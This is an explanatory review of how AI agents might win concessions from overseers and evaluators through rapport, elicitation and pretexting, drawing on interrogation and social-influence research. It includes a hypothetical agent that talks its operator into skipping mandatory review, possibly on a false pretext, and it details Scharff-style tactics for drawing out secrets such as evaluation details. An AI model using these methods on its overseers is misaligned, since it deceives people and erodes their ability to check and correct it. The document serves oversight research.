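# How AI systems could win concessions from their overseers by building rapport

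## What does it mean for an AI system to win a concession through rapport?

People who supervise AI systems hold powers that the systems lack. They can hand over a password, approve an action, pass a model in a safety test or switch it off. AI developers count on these powers as a safeguard, which depends on the supervisors' judgement. That judgement is affected by how pleasant, familiar and reliable the other party seems. Psychologists, police forces and security services have long studied how one person uses friendly conversation to get information or favours from another. AI systems now work alongside people for weeks at a time, so they could in principle influence their supervisors in the same way.

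In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company uses an AI agent, a model that uses tools to act over many steps, to maintain its billing software. Company rules require a second engineer to review every change before it goes live. For six weeks, the agent has done good work for the woman who runs it, following her preferences, thanking her for corrections and rarely making mistakes. One Friday, it tells her that a fix is ready and that the second engineer is away. It asks whether this change could go live without the second engineer's review, just this once, and she agrees.

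Her yes could have several causes. She may have weighed six weeks of good work and judged the risk small. She may also have found it awkward to refuse such an agreeable partner, believed a false story about the second engineer, or stopped looking closely. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and one of them described the last of these causes: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." These causes look alike from the outside, and each would need a different remedy.

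An overseer is anyone whose job is to test, supervise, approve or stop an AI system. The woman in the example is an operator, which means she runs the agent and decides what it may do. An evaluator is an overseer who tests or grades a model, often before its release. In a small company, one person may do both jobs.

The agent obtained a concession from her, meaning something that the rules or her own prior judgement would have withheld. Here it was a permission, but it could also have been a secret, such as a password or the fact that a task is a test. An evaluator can concede a lenient grade, and an overseer with authority over shutdown can agree to delay it. Defining a concession partly by prior judgement lets researchers compare the decision with what the same person would have decided on the first day, or with what a colleague who had never worked with the agent would decide now.

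### Rapport, and the argument over what it is

Rapport is a sense of mutual attention, goodwill and ease between two parties in a conversation. Most researchers who study interviewing start from the three-part model in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990). Mutual attention is each party's focus on what the other is saying or doing. Positivity is friendliness and care. Coordination is the feeling of being in step, which shows in smooth turn-taking and few misunderstandings. The parts don't always occur together. Old friends in a heated argument coordinate well without much positivity, and strangers on a busy crosswalk coordinate their movements while taking no interest in one another.

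Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal proposed that the parts of rapport change in importance as a relationship develops. Strangers expect some awkwardness and judge a first meeting largely by its warmth. People who know each other well can be blunt without harming rapport, and they notice instead whether the exchange runs smoothly. Attention matters throughout. If this holds for the operator, by the sixth week her sense of rapport depends more on how easily the work goes than on the agent's thanks, and a colleague watching only for flattery would miss most of what sustains that rapport.

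On this account, the agent does not have to feel anything to build rapport. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal noted that a person can display interest and warmth without feeling them, and that the other party may still experience rapport. However, their theory deals with people who can see each other's faces and postures, and they thought coordination was much harder to fake than friendliness. Experiments are needed to find out how far the theory applies to text conversations.

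The three-part model is popular, but researchers still don't agree on how to define rapport. Neequaye and Mac Giolla (2022), in *The Use of the Term Rapport in the Investigative Interviewing Literature*, collected 228 publications that discuss rapport in police and intelligence interviews. Only 32 defined the word, and they gave 22 different definitions. Fifteen of the 22 mentioned something positive in the interaction, five mentioned trust and two mentioned respect. No attribute appeared in all of them. Under the US Army's field manual, rapport can even be based on fear, while the British police model calls for genuine openness and an interest in the interviewee's welfare.

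Seven of the definitions treated success as part of rapport, for example by including the interviewee's cooperation. If rapport includes cooperation, the claim that rapport makes people cooperate is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it.

Several reviewers of the paper doubted that any of this matters as long as studies keep finding that people disclose more when interviewers try to build rapport. Neequaye and Mac Giolla answered that if two quite different drugs both relieved depression and doctors gave them the same name, patients would still get better, but the science of why would be confused. Other reviewers argued that rapport with a willing witness must differ from rapport with a hostile suspect. The two psychologists replied that only the importance of the ingredients changes, with trust perhaps mattering more with the suspect, and they urged researchers to name the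 ingredient they had tested. This advice is sound for AI oversight too, because a remedy for flattery would not address the ease that comes from long familiarity.

Researchers still don't agree on what rapport means. *Why rapport seems challenging to define*, a follow-up on 19 newer publications, found that about half gave no single definition and that the definitions in the rest all differed. In 2024 Brouillard, Gabbert and Scott, in *Addressing current issues in assessing professional rapport*, evaluated 126 measures of rapport from 111 articles and found limited consistency and validity. They also pointed out that the three-part model describes rapport that arises by itself in social life, whereas a police officer or a counsellor builds it on purpose, under time pressure and with unequal power. Rao (2026), in *The Problem with Rapport in Interview-Based Studies*, writes that sociologists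 who interview people for research also use the term in many ways, yet still treat rapport as a route to more honest answers.

### Elicitation and pretexting

Rapport is a state of a conversation. Elicitation and pretexting are things that one party does, with or without it.

Elicitation means drawing out information through conversation without openly asking for it. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* adds that the person doing it avoids raising suspicion that they are after specific facts. For example, an agent might chat with an evaluator about her week and learn which of its tasks she will grade. This is elicitation if the agent had the chat in order to learn that. Everything the agent says can be true, but the evaluator doesn't know it is seeking specific information, which also makes elicitation easy to deny afterwards.

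Pretexting is the use of a false identity or an invented reason to obtain information or a favour. If the second engineer was at her desk that Friday, the agent's request was a pretext. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its entry on pretexting, *CAPEC-407*, is filed under both information elicitation and the manipulation of human behaviour, because the invented story can be used to extract a fact or to prompt an action.

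Rapport, elicitation and pretexting combine easily. Rapport keeps a conversation going long enough for elicitation to work, and it gives the listener a social reason not to check a story. A pretext can also come first and provide a reason for the friendly conversation. MITRE lists knowledge of the particular target as a precondition, since a story has to suit the listener and any hole in it is likely to expose the lie. Six weeks of shared work would provide much of that knowledge. But a pretext can also succeed on a total stranger, and rapport can win a concession without any lie, so evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

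### Telling, doing and believing

Studies of influence measure different outcomes, and reports of them often conflate these outcomes. Disclosure is giving information. Compliance is doing what another party asks, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. Belief change is a shift in what a person thinks is true or good. The operator may skip the second reading while still believing that second readings are necessary, which is compliance without belief change. An evaluator may come to think a model is safe and still fail it because the test's rules don't take her opinion into account. A person can also disclose a fact without changing their mind or complying with a request, since in elicitation nobody makes a request.

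Evidence that rapport affects one outcome therefore does not show that it affects another. Experiments on police interviewing mostly count the details that people disclose. Even if friendliness raises that count, it might not get anyone to approve a risky command.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in belief separately from behavior. Participants rate their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after interacting with a model. Those who start out neutral or on the model's side count as influenced if their view strengthens, while those who start out opposed count only if they cross the midpoint. The share of people who "changed their minds" therefore doesn't show how far anyone moved, since a shift from 49 to 51 counts but a shift from 10 to 45 does not.

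The same work distinguishes a model's propensity to manipulate (how often it shows manipulative behaviour) from its efficacy (how that behaviour affects people). A model may try often and fail, or try rarely but succeed when it does.

### Earned trust and manipulation

Some concessions are right. Suppose the billing fix alters one line of text on an invoice, the agent has made two hundred similar changes without a fault, and it shows the operator the line and the test results. It asks openly, and she can inspect its reasons. If she agrees, she breaks a rule, and the company may object, but the agent hasn't manipulated her. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. One test for it is whether she would still agree if she knew everything the agent had done to get her agreement and why it had worked.

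Trust also differs from rapport. The doctoral researcher Lina Hillner distinguishes them in *Rapport and trust*, a short article published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. She treats rapport as the quality of the current exchange, and trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects a good outcome. Trust needs repeated good experiences. An intelligence source who has dealt with the same officer for two years may talk freely after a stiff conversation, because the trust makes up for the missing rapport. The operator probably has both with her agent, and a study that measured only one could attribute the other's effect to it.

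Trust is hard to judge from behaviour, even with records of real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, the AI developer's coding agent. Newer users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. The first trend alone looks like declining vigilance, but Anthropic interprets the two together as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though the company has an interest in this interpretation, and the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

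A good record can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. The code still passed the study's hidden checks, so nothing signalled a failure. Participants often missed these silent defects while feeling highly confident. An overseer remembers each missed defect as another success, so six weeks of apparently faultless work is much stronger evidence of reliability if someone was checking it.

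An agent can win concessions through rapport without wanting anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) brings together research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people when this is not warranted. Sycophantic models endorse what users say more often than human judges do in the same situations, and users prefer and trust these models over less flattering ones. Exchanges that feel helpful can therefore weaken the scepticism that oversight depends on. Training that rewards approval could produce a sycophantic model that has no plan to influence anyone. The operator's judgement may be just as impaired as if the model had such a plan, although a model without one is less likely to time its charm for when it needs a favour.

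People have never agreed on when friendliness becomes pressure. *How Multiple Interviews and Interview Framing Influence the Development and Maintenance of Rapport* (2023) reports an argument by Crough and colleagues that even humane, open-minded police interviewing is somewhat coercive, because the officer builds rapport deliberately and what the suspect then reveals may harm the suspect. The officer can do this without lying. Much of what an AI system might do to win over an overseer would be open to the same dispute.

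### What different kinds of study can show

To find out whether rapport caused the operator to agree, a researcher would want a randomised experiment. The researcher randomly assigns some overseers to a warm agent and others to a neutral one that works equally well, and both agents then make the same request. With enough people, the groups differ on average only in the agent they met, so a difference in how many agree is the effect of the warmth. Such an experiment is less realistic, however, because participants usually know that they are in a study, nothing of theirs is at stake, and they spend an hour with the agent in a laboratory rather than six weeks at work.

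*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of people doing their real jobs, where their decisions had real consequences. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, and compared the early and late halves of each reviewer's history. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half, about one extra approval in every fifteen reviews, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code as they gained experience. The design cannot isolate the cause, because the agents received updates during the period and the study had no direct measure of code quality. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than earned trust does, since reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so fewer comments are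 consistent with either explanation.

To compare results across studies, researchers often convert them to a standardised effect size, written d. For two groups the formula is

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how widely individuals spread around their average. By a common convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If two groups differ by a d of 0.25 and their scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference at all.

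Among the code reviewers, for example, approval rates rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points per person, and the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Dividing the first number by the second gives roughly the d of 0.25 that Yu and colleagues report. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Because the calculation uses the spread of changes within people, this 0.25 is not interchangeable with a 0.25 from an experiment on two separate groups. The size of a d also doesn't show what caused the change, and even a large d from a field study can result from something that nobody measured.

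Habit is the most likely other cause of concessions that seem to come from rapport. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which a single permission prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement for these prompts, so the exact figures call for some caution. Still, most testers let the command through, even though the test did not vary how friendly the agent was. An experiment on rapport therefore needs a comparison group that has spent just as long with an equally reliable but colder agent. Otherwise, it would attribute approvals to rapport that were due to habit.

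## How do skilled interviewers get people to tell them more?

All the major guidelines for police and intelligence interviewing recommend building rapport, on the theory that people tell more to someone they get on with. Gabbert, Hope and colleagues mapped the evidence for this in *Exploring the Use of Rapport in Professional Information-Gathering Contexts*. They screened 4,758 articles and kept 35 studies of adults in which researchers had varied or measured rapport and recorded what people disclosed. Seventeen were experiments, and most of the rest were surveys or observations of real interviews. In 21 of the 35, the interviewees were suspects or intelligence sources, who may have good reasons to keep quiet.

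Thirty-two of the 35 studies supported, at least in part, the idea that rapport increases disclosure. In one analysis of real suspect interviews, officers who were good at establishing and maintaining rapport were five times more likely to get a comprehensive account or a full confession. But the tally of 32 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it ignores the size of the effects and includes studies that gave only partial support. In one of these, rapport made witnesses more accurate when they answered open questions but made no difference when the questions were specific. Almost every team also invented its own measure of rapport, and a team reused another team's questionnaire only once.

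Interviewers can clearly make people feel rapport. In all 13 experiments that directly varied rapport and asked interviewees about it, interviewees rated it higher when the interviewer had tried to build it. It is much less certain that this feeling makes people talk, because researchers rarely test the link. Duke and colleagues tested it by comparing an interrogator who emphasised cooperation with one who focused on the withholding of information, an approach the researchers expected to make people anxious. Participants reported high rapport with both interrogators but disclosed more to the second, and the rapport they reported did not explain the difference.

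Two other studies in the map went against the general trend. Kelly and colleagues found that rapport-building was common in real interrogations but had no significant relationship with whether suspects confessed. Beune and colleagues found that active listening could backfire with suspects from cultures where people leave much of their meaning unsaid. These suspects responded by refusing to give information.

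### Confessions, true and false

Police forces mostly discuss rapport as an alternative to pressure. In the accusatorial style, common in the United States, the interrogator assumes that the suspect is guilty, rejects denials, and may exaggerate or invent evidence. In the information-gathering style, which Britain, Norway and New Zealand use, the officer builds rapport, asks for the suspect's account, listens to it, and only then raises contradictions.

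Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) pooled 29 laboratory experiments on these styles in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, which the Campbell Collaboration published as a systematic review. Many of the experiments also had a control condition, in which the researcher simply asked participants whether they had done what they were accused of or asked them to sign a confession.

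Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2012) describe the two usual set-ups in the first edition of the review. In one, a researcher tells students not to press a certain key on a computer. The computer crashes, and the researcher falsely accuses each student of pressing the key and asks for a signed confession. In the original experiment, between 35% and 100% of students signed, depending on the condition. In the other, someone secretly working for the researchers persuades some participants to cheat on a task, so the researchers know who is guilty.

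The clearest result is that the accusatorial style multiplied the odds of a false confession by 4.4 compared with information-gathering (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 11). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of innocent people confessed to an information-gathering interviewer, about 33% would confess to an accusatorial one, with a confidence interval of 16% to 55%.

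Guilty people confessed more often to an information-gathering interviewer than to one who simply asked, with an odds ratio of 2.4. If half of them confessed when simply asked, about 70% would confess to the information-gathering interviewer. This style also seemed to do better than the accusatorial one, but the interval for that comparison barely includes no difference, and Catlin and colleagues rate their certainty in it as low.

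These results are only indirect evidence about rapport. The information-gathering approach combines rapport with memory aids and a planned way of presenting evidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from rapport. Most of the participants were American college students, who risked embarrassment and perhaps some trouble with the researcher, but not prison.

Still, false confessions are about as close as this research comes to a model of a concession. A person signs a statement they had good reason not to sign and may not believe. A sympathetic manner can contribute to this. Catlin and colleagues separately analysed one part of the accusatorial style, minimisation, in which the interrogator offers excuses for the act and hints at leniency. The odds of a false confession were about four times as high with minimisation as with information-gathering. Their checks raised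 doubts about the consistency of this more detailed analysis, so the figure is uncertain, but it is a reason not to treat all friendly approaches as one method.

People also seem to hold out better when they are sure of the facts. In an unpublished experiment that Meissner and colleagues included, researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, sometimes with a false witness to back them up. None of the students confessed, presumably because people know whether they have broken a lamp. It is much harder to be sure about one keystroke. Many of an overseer's decisions are also hard to be sure about, since she may not remember exactly what she approved three weeks ago or on what condition.

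In real police stations, the difference between the styles largely disappears. Meissner and colleagues pooled five field studies and found that both styles were associated with more confessions, with similar effect sizes (g, a measure closely related to d, was 0.90 for accusatorial methods and 0.86 for information-gathering). However, each figure comes from only two or three studies, and researchers rarely know who is guilty outside the laboratory. Some of the confessions to accusatorial interrogators may have been false, and a field study would count them as successes.

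### Terrorism suspects on tape

In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013) studied terrorism suspects, who had much more to lose than college students. They analysed 288 hours of video from 418 recordings of police interviews involving 58 interrogators. Courts later convicted all of the suspects, so false confessions are less likely to have distorted the findings.

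The researchers scored how closely the interrogator followed five principles of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that strengthens a person's own reasons for change. CREST's *Building good rapport in interviews*, by the same team, explains that following them means giving the person choices, accepting their account without judgement, adapting as the account changes, drawing out their thoughts without suggesting any, and showing concern for their situation.

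They also scored how the two parties treated each other on two scales, one running from authoritative to passive and the other from challenging to cooperative. Each kind of behaviour had a constructive form and a harmful one, so an interrogator could challenge a suspect firmly and still score well. Rapport in this scheme is therefore different from simply being nice. Finally, the researchers measured each interview's yield, meaning the useful information it produced about motive, opportunity and capability, and about people, places, actions and times.

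When interrogators followed the five rapport-building principles more closely, suspects tended to behave more constructively, and suspects who did so tended to disclose more. Harmful behaviour by the interrogator had the opposite effect, and even a small amount of it was associated with less disclosure. The scores came from people watching the recordings, so they don't show whether the suspects felt any rapport.

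The direction of cause is also uncertain, because it is easier to be patient and understanding with a suspect who is already talking than with one who refuses to. According to CREST's article, constructive behaviour by interviewers "produced" constructive behaviour by suspects, but the interviews weren't randomised, so the recordings can't establish this. The article also mentions 29 suspects. If these are the people in the 418 recordings, each accounts for about 14 interviews on average, and a few talkative suspects could have strongly influenced the results. The same team has since analysed 804 tapes of interviews with 75 suspects to find out which skills matter, and the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows* reports a favourable result.

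The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, an American government body led by the FBI, funded the development of the coding scheme. It has also supported training in information-gathering methods, and two of the four people who wrote the first Campbell review were on assignment to it at the time. These ties make the studies less independent of each other than their number suggests, though they don't make the findings wrong.

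### Which parts of rapport matter?

In Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's model, rapport consists of attention, positivity and coordination, which may not contribute equally to disclosure. Nunan, Stanier and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield*, tested this on 105 real telephone calls between English police officers and their informants. The calls lasted seven minutes on average, and the officers didn't know that researchers would analyse them. The researchers counted the officer's remarks that showed attention, positivity or coordination, and compared the counts with the amount of intelligence the informant gave.

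Attention and coordination both correlated with the amount of intelligence gathered, but positivity did not. Collins and Carthy had earlier found the same pattern in 82 transcripts of interviews with people suspected of sexual offences. This suggests that interviewers learn more by listening closely and keeping the conversation running smoothly than by being friendly.

In these counts, the information could be causing the attention rather than the reverse. Signs of attention include small encouraging noises, summaries and follow-up questions, and an informant who says more gives the officer more to encourage, summarise and follow up. The calls also involved only seven officers and seven informants, all from one police force. Still, neither person could see the other's face, so the calls resemble a conversation with an AI system more closely than most research on rapport does.

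An experiment can test whether rapport leads people to say more, rather than the reverse. In *Rapport building and witness memory*, Nahouli, Dando and colleagues (2021) showed 80 adults a short film of a bar fight. A day later, the same man interviewed each of them in one of four ways. He built rapport with one group through words, by asking about their lives, telling them about himself, reassuring them, summarising their answers and using their names. With a second group, he built it through behaviour, such as smiling, nodding, making eye contact and speaking in a lively voice. A third group got both and a fourth got neither.

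Participants whose interviewer behaved in a friendly way recalled 69.9 correct details on average, against 61.5 for those whose interviewer did not, and their errors did not increase significantly. The standard deviations in the two groups were about 12, so the effect size (Cohen's d) was roughly 0.7. Friendly words did not increase the number of correct details. When participants first told the story freely, those who had heard the friendly words were slightly less accurate, at 84% against 88%.

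In this experiment, felt rapport rose along with disclosure, and both depended on the interviewer's manner. Participants rated his friendliness from 1 to 5, and he averaged 2.25 when he used neither rapport-building words nor rapport-building behaviour, 2.60 with the words alone, 4.25 with the behaviour alone and 4.45 with both.

This is a poor reason to feel reassured about AI systems that communicate only in text, even though words are all they have.

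When the interviewer used words alone, he asked people about their jobs in a monotone, sitting stiffly and barely looking at them. Friendly words seem odd coming from someone who looks bored, but they don't seem odd on a screen, where people don't expect to see a smile. The interviewer's coldness in the comparison groups may also have put people off. If so, part of the gain from rapport came from avoiding that discomfort.

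Witnesses like these also differ from people with something to hide, because they were trying to remember a film and had no reason to withhold any of it. Researchers think rapport helps witnesses by making the interview less socially demanding, which leaves more mental effort for remembering, and by making them willing to try harder. A suspect or an informant usually remembers well enough and is deciding what to say. An evaluator who knows which tasks are tests is also deciding what to say, so eyewitness experiments provide little evidence about whether rapport would lead her to reveal which ones they are. The evidence from suspects and informants is more relevant to her, but it is mostly correlational.

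### The Scharff technique

Psychologists have studied the methods of Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War, through experiments on people with something to hide. U-Today's *Secrets of the ‘Master Interrogator’* describes how he took prisoners for walks, got them cigarettes and let them read newspapers. Simon Oleszkiewicz, a researcher who has studied Scharff's methods, told the magazine that Scharff's personality, which people used to credit for his success, only partly explains it. He thinks Scharff succeeded by letting prisoners believe that their defences were still working.

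*Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016) lists three defences that prisoners used against interrogators. A prisoner would decide to say little, try to work out what the interrogator wanted so he could withhold it, and see no point in hiding what the interrogator already knew. Nunan and colleagues mention modern suspects answering "no comment", retracting statements and claiming to have bad memories. They report that suspects in terrorism cases used such tactics less when the interrogator treated them with respect.

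The modern version of Scharff's technique has five tactics, each of which makes it harder for the source to use these defences. The first is to keep the conversation friendly, so that talking feels normal and no moment stands out as one that calls for caution.

The second is not pressing for information. The interviewer asks few questions or none, because questions reveal what the interviewer doesn't know. If the interviewer asks for the date of a planned attack, the source can infer that the interviewer doesn't have it, and a source who wants to hold back the most valuable facts then knows that the date is one of them.

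Third, the interviewer appears to know everything already. He begins by recounting what he knows, without revealing the gaps, then leaves room for the source to add to it. A source who wants to seem helpful has to offer something new. The source is also likely to assume that the interviewer knows more than he has said, and to see little reason to withhold a fact the interviewer seems to have already.

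May and Granhag tested two ways of creating this impression, with 60 participants in each of two experiments. Participants played an informant and telephoned a police contact, who recounted part of what he knew before a staged interruption ended the call. In one version, the contact first said that he had most of the important information. When he didn't say this, participants thought he knew more, and they searched less for gaps in his knowledge. May and Granhag had predicted this, reasoning that openly claiming to know nearly everything puts people on their guard and gives them something to test.

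The fourth tactic is to state a claim as if it were known, instead of asking a question, and let the source confirm or deny it. This hides the interviewer's uncertainty, and confirming a claim feels like less of a contribution than answering a question. But the tactic depends on having a good guess. In his doctoral thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016), Oleszkiewicz compared interviewers whose claims included the correct answer with interviewers who mixed correct and incorrect claims. The first group obtained more new information.

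Finally, the interviewer treats new information as familiar or unimportant. If the interviewer reacted visibly, the source would learn which fact was valuable and that he had just given it away. Without knowing this, the source can't easily adjust what he says next.

An AI system could have some of these advantages without any technique. An agent with access to a project's files, messages and calendar may actually know most of what its overseers know, so it doesn't have to pretend. It also has no face to show a reaction. An overseer who shares things freely because "it has probably seen this anyway" is applying the prisoners' third rule, and she may often be right. The risk is that she also shares the few facts the agent hasn't seen, such as how the next evaluation will work.

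### Do sources tell Scharff interviewers more?

Most experiments on the technique use the same role-play. Participants receive some details of a planned terrorist attack and play an informant who needs help from the police but sympathises with the group behind the attack. They are told to reveal neither too much nor too little. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* explains the reasoning behind such instructions. Real informants often have conflicting goals. For example, telling the police about a drug gang may make the neighbourhood safer but also expose the informant to the gang's revenge.

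Researchers then measure how much the source revealed that was new to the interviewer, how easily the source could tell what the interviewer wanted, and how much the source thinks they revealed. These measures don't always move together, so an interviewer might learn nothing extra and still leave the source with a false idea of what happened.

The first test, *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, divided 93 participants among an interviewer who used four Scharff tactics, one who asked only open questions and one who asked only specific questions. All three obtained about the same amount of new information. Participants found the Scharff interviewer's aims harder to work out. The Scharff group also gave lower estimates of how much they had revealed than the group asked specific questions did, although both groups had revealed about the same amount.

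Later experiments were more favourable to the Scharff technique. They usually compared it with the direct approach, a mixture of open and specific questions common in intelligence work. Oleszkiewicz's thesis reports three experiments, with 60, 119 and 200 participants, and the technique obtained more new information in each. The third varied how willing the sources were to cooperate, and the advantage was greatest with the less cooperative ones. In *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz ran a similar comparison with 90 participants. According to May and Granhag's summary, interviewers who first presented what they knew and then asked an open question learned more than those who asked the open question alone.

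*Eliciting information from human sources* tested the technique with professionals, rather than researchers, as the interviewers. Half of the 64 Norwegian police handlers, all experienced with informants, were trained in the technique, and the others used whatever methods they liked. Each handler then interviewed a police trainee playing a partly cooperative source. The untrained handlers asked many explicit questions and tried to persuade the source to talk. The trained handlers obtained more information, though they asked few if any explicit questions and seemed less eager for it.

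Two other experiments found no such gain. In one, 180 people worked in groups of three that knew about a planned attack, and interviewers then questioned each person separately. The Scharff technique and the direct approach produced equal amounts of new information. In the other, 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers each interviewed two students playing informants. Officers trained in the technique got an average of 4.9 new pieces of information from each informant, and untrained officers got 4.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

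| Participants | Compared with | New information | How sources judged their own disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93, first test | Open questions; specific questions | No difference | Lower with Scharff or open questions than with specific ones |
| 60, 119 and 200, Oleszkiewicz's thesis | Direct approach | More with Scharff | Too low with Scharff |
| 180, in groups of three | Direct approach | No difference | Too low with Scharff, too high with the direct approach |
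| 37 military officers and their sources | Officers' usual methods | No clear difference | About right with Scharff, too high with usual methods |

Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, pooled the experiments and concluded that the technique obtains more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable and leads people to underestimate what they revealed. He also thought many questions remained open and called for measures closer to results that matter in practice. An extra piece of information in a role-play might be important, such as the location of a bomb, or it might be useless.

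The technique seems to help on average, but not dependably. The evidence also comes from a small number of researchers. Pär Anders Granhag of the University of Gothenburg co-wrote all three papers in Oleszkiewicz's thesis and both papers with May, and Oleszkiewicz is developing training for police and military officers based on the technique. They have published disappointing results along with good ones, which counts in their favour. But a group with no stake in the technique would need to repeat the main experiments before anyone could be confident of the size of the gain.

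The role-play is another limitation. A student who has spent 20 minutes learning about an invented terrorist group has no friends in it and no fear of it, and real loyalty might make people more careful about what they say. But participants also know they are about to face an interviewer and have to manage what they reveal. An engineer chatting with a coding agent gets no such warning and may not be thinking about what to reveal.

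### People misjudge how much they have told

The Scharff technique more consistently leads sources to underestimate how much they revealed than it gets them to reveal more, and that underestimation may matter more for oversight. In all three thesis experiments, people who spoke to a Scharff interviewer thought they had revealed less new information than they had. The same happened in the groups of three, where the interviewer learned nothing extra.

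In the military experiment, sources who spoke to trained officers believed on average that they had given 5.4 new pieces of information and had actually given 4.9, so as a group they were about right. Sources who faced ordinary questioning from untrained officers overestimated by much more, believing they had given 7.3 pieces when they had given 4.2. Even so, 35% of the sources in the trained group underestimated what they had revealed, compared with 13% in the other group.

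People seem to judge how much they have told partly by how hard the other person worked to get it. In the same experiment, sources tended to overestimate more when the officer asked more questions, and to underestimate more when he began by presenting more of what he knew. The first Scharff test also fits this, since people asked only open questions thought they had disclosed as little as people interviewed with the full technique did. If so, underestimation doesn't require a trained interrogator, and any relaxed conversation with few pointed questions might produce it, including one with an AI model that has no aim of learning anything.

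People are also bad at judging what the other party wanted. Sources in the military experiment said that the trained officers' aims were harder to read than those of officers who asked direct questions. But when the researchers compared the sources' lists of what they thought the officer wanted with the officers' own lists, both groups of sources did equally badly, matching a little over a third.

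An evaluator's memory of a conversation is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned from her. She may have revealed something important in a chat she remembers as easy and harmless, or less than she fears in one where she remembers being grilled. Reading the transcript with the secret in mind would settle the question.

In the experiment with groups of three, people who had spoken to a Scharff interviewer also overestimated how much the other members of their group had revealed. Overseers who work with the same agent could make this mistake about one another. Each might mention a detail assuming that a colleague already had, when nobody had.

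## Why do people grant requests that rest on a false story or a small kindness?

Interviewers who use the Scharff technique hardly ask for anything, but most concessions begin with an open request. When the favour is small, people seldom think hard about the answer. Burger and Caldwell (2011) note that most people will lend a co-worker $10 with little or no hesitation. For such favours, people apply rules of thumb learned over a lifetime instead of weighing the pros and cons each time.

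It usually makes sense to do what a doctor on a hospital ward asks, to return favours, to help people one likes and to keep supporting a cause one has already supported. A false story or a small gift can trigger the same habits in situations where those habits don't fit. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) reviews decades of experiments on such habits, most of them on people who didn't know they were being studied.

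### Apparent authority

People who follow an order can come to feel that the person who gave it is responsible for the result. The psychologist Stanley Milgram used this idea to explain why volunteers in his laboratory obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. A simpler reason to obey is that people in authority often know more. Both reasons can also lead people to obey someone who only seems to have authority.

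In 1966 Hofling and colleagues tested whether hospital nurses would follow an improper order from a stranger who claimed to be a doctor. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The nurses didn't know him, hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone, and the label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give the drug, which was a harmless fake, before an observer stopped them. The researchers also described the situation to other nurses and students, and almost all wrote that they would refuse. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, says a main purpose of the study was to examine this gap between written answers and real behaviour.

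According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who obeyed had noticed that the dose was too high, and the others never checked. A bigger warning on the box might have stopped the nurses who didn't check, but it would have done little to stop those who had read the label and deferred to the doctor anyway.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977, but they used Valium, which the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to their colleagues before acting. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's student revision card, *Hofling et al. (1966)*. Simply Psychology explains that a nurse who knows what an overdose does can justify her refusal by pointing to the harm. Colleagues can also tell her that the order looks wrong to them.

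Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the working conditions, so their result doesn't show which mattered more. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the 11 years between the studies. Still, the fall from 95% to 11% is far too large to be chance, and it suggests that whether people obey an order given by telephone depends heavily on whether they can judge it for themselves.

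An overseer who has to approve code she doesn't understand is in much the same position as the nurses with the Astroten. If the agent adds that a senior engineer has already looked at the change, she also has someone else to hold responsible. Even 11% is a high rate if a system can make the same request to many overseers and needs only one to agree.

### Reciprocity

People feel they should return a favour, even one they never asked for, and they expect disapproval if they don't. In the conference talk *Social Engineering by Chocolate*, Melzer (2017) points out that this sense of obligation can lead to very unequal exchanges, and that it is stronger when the chance to repay comes soon after the gift.

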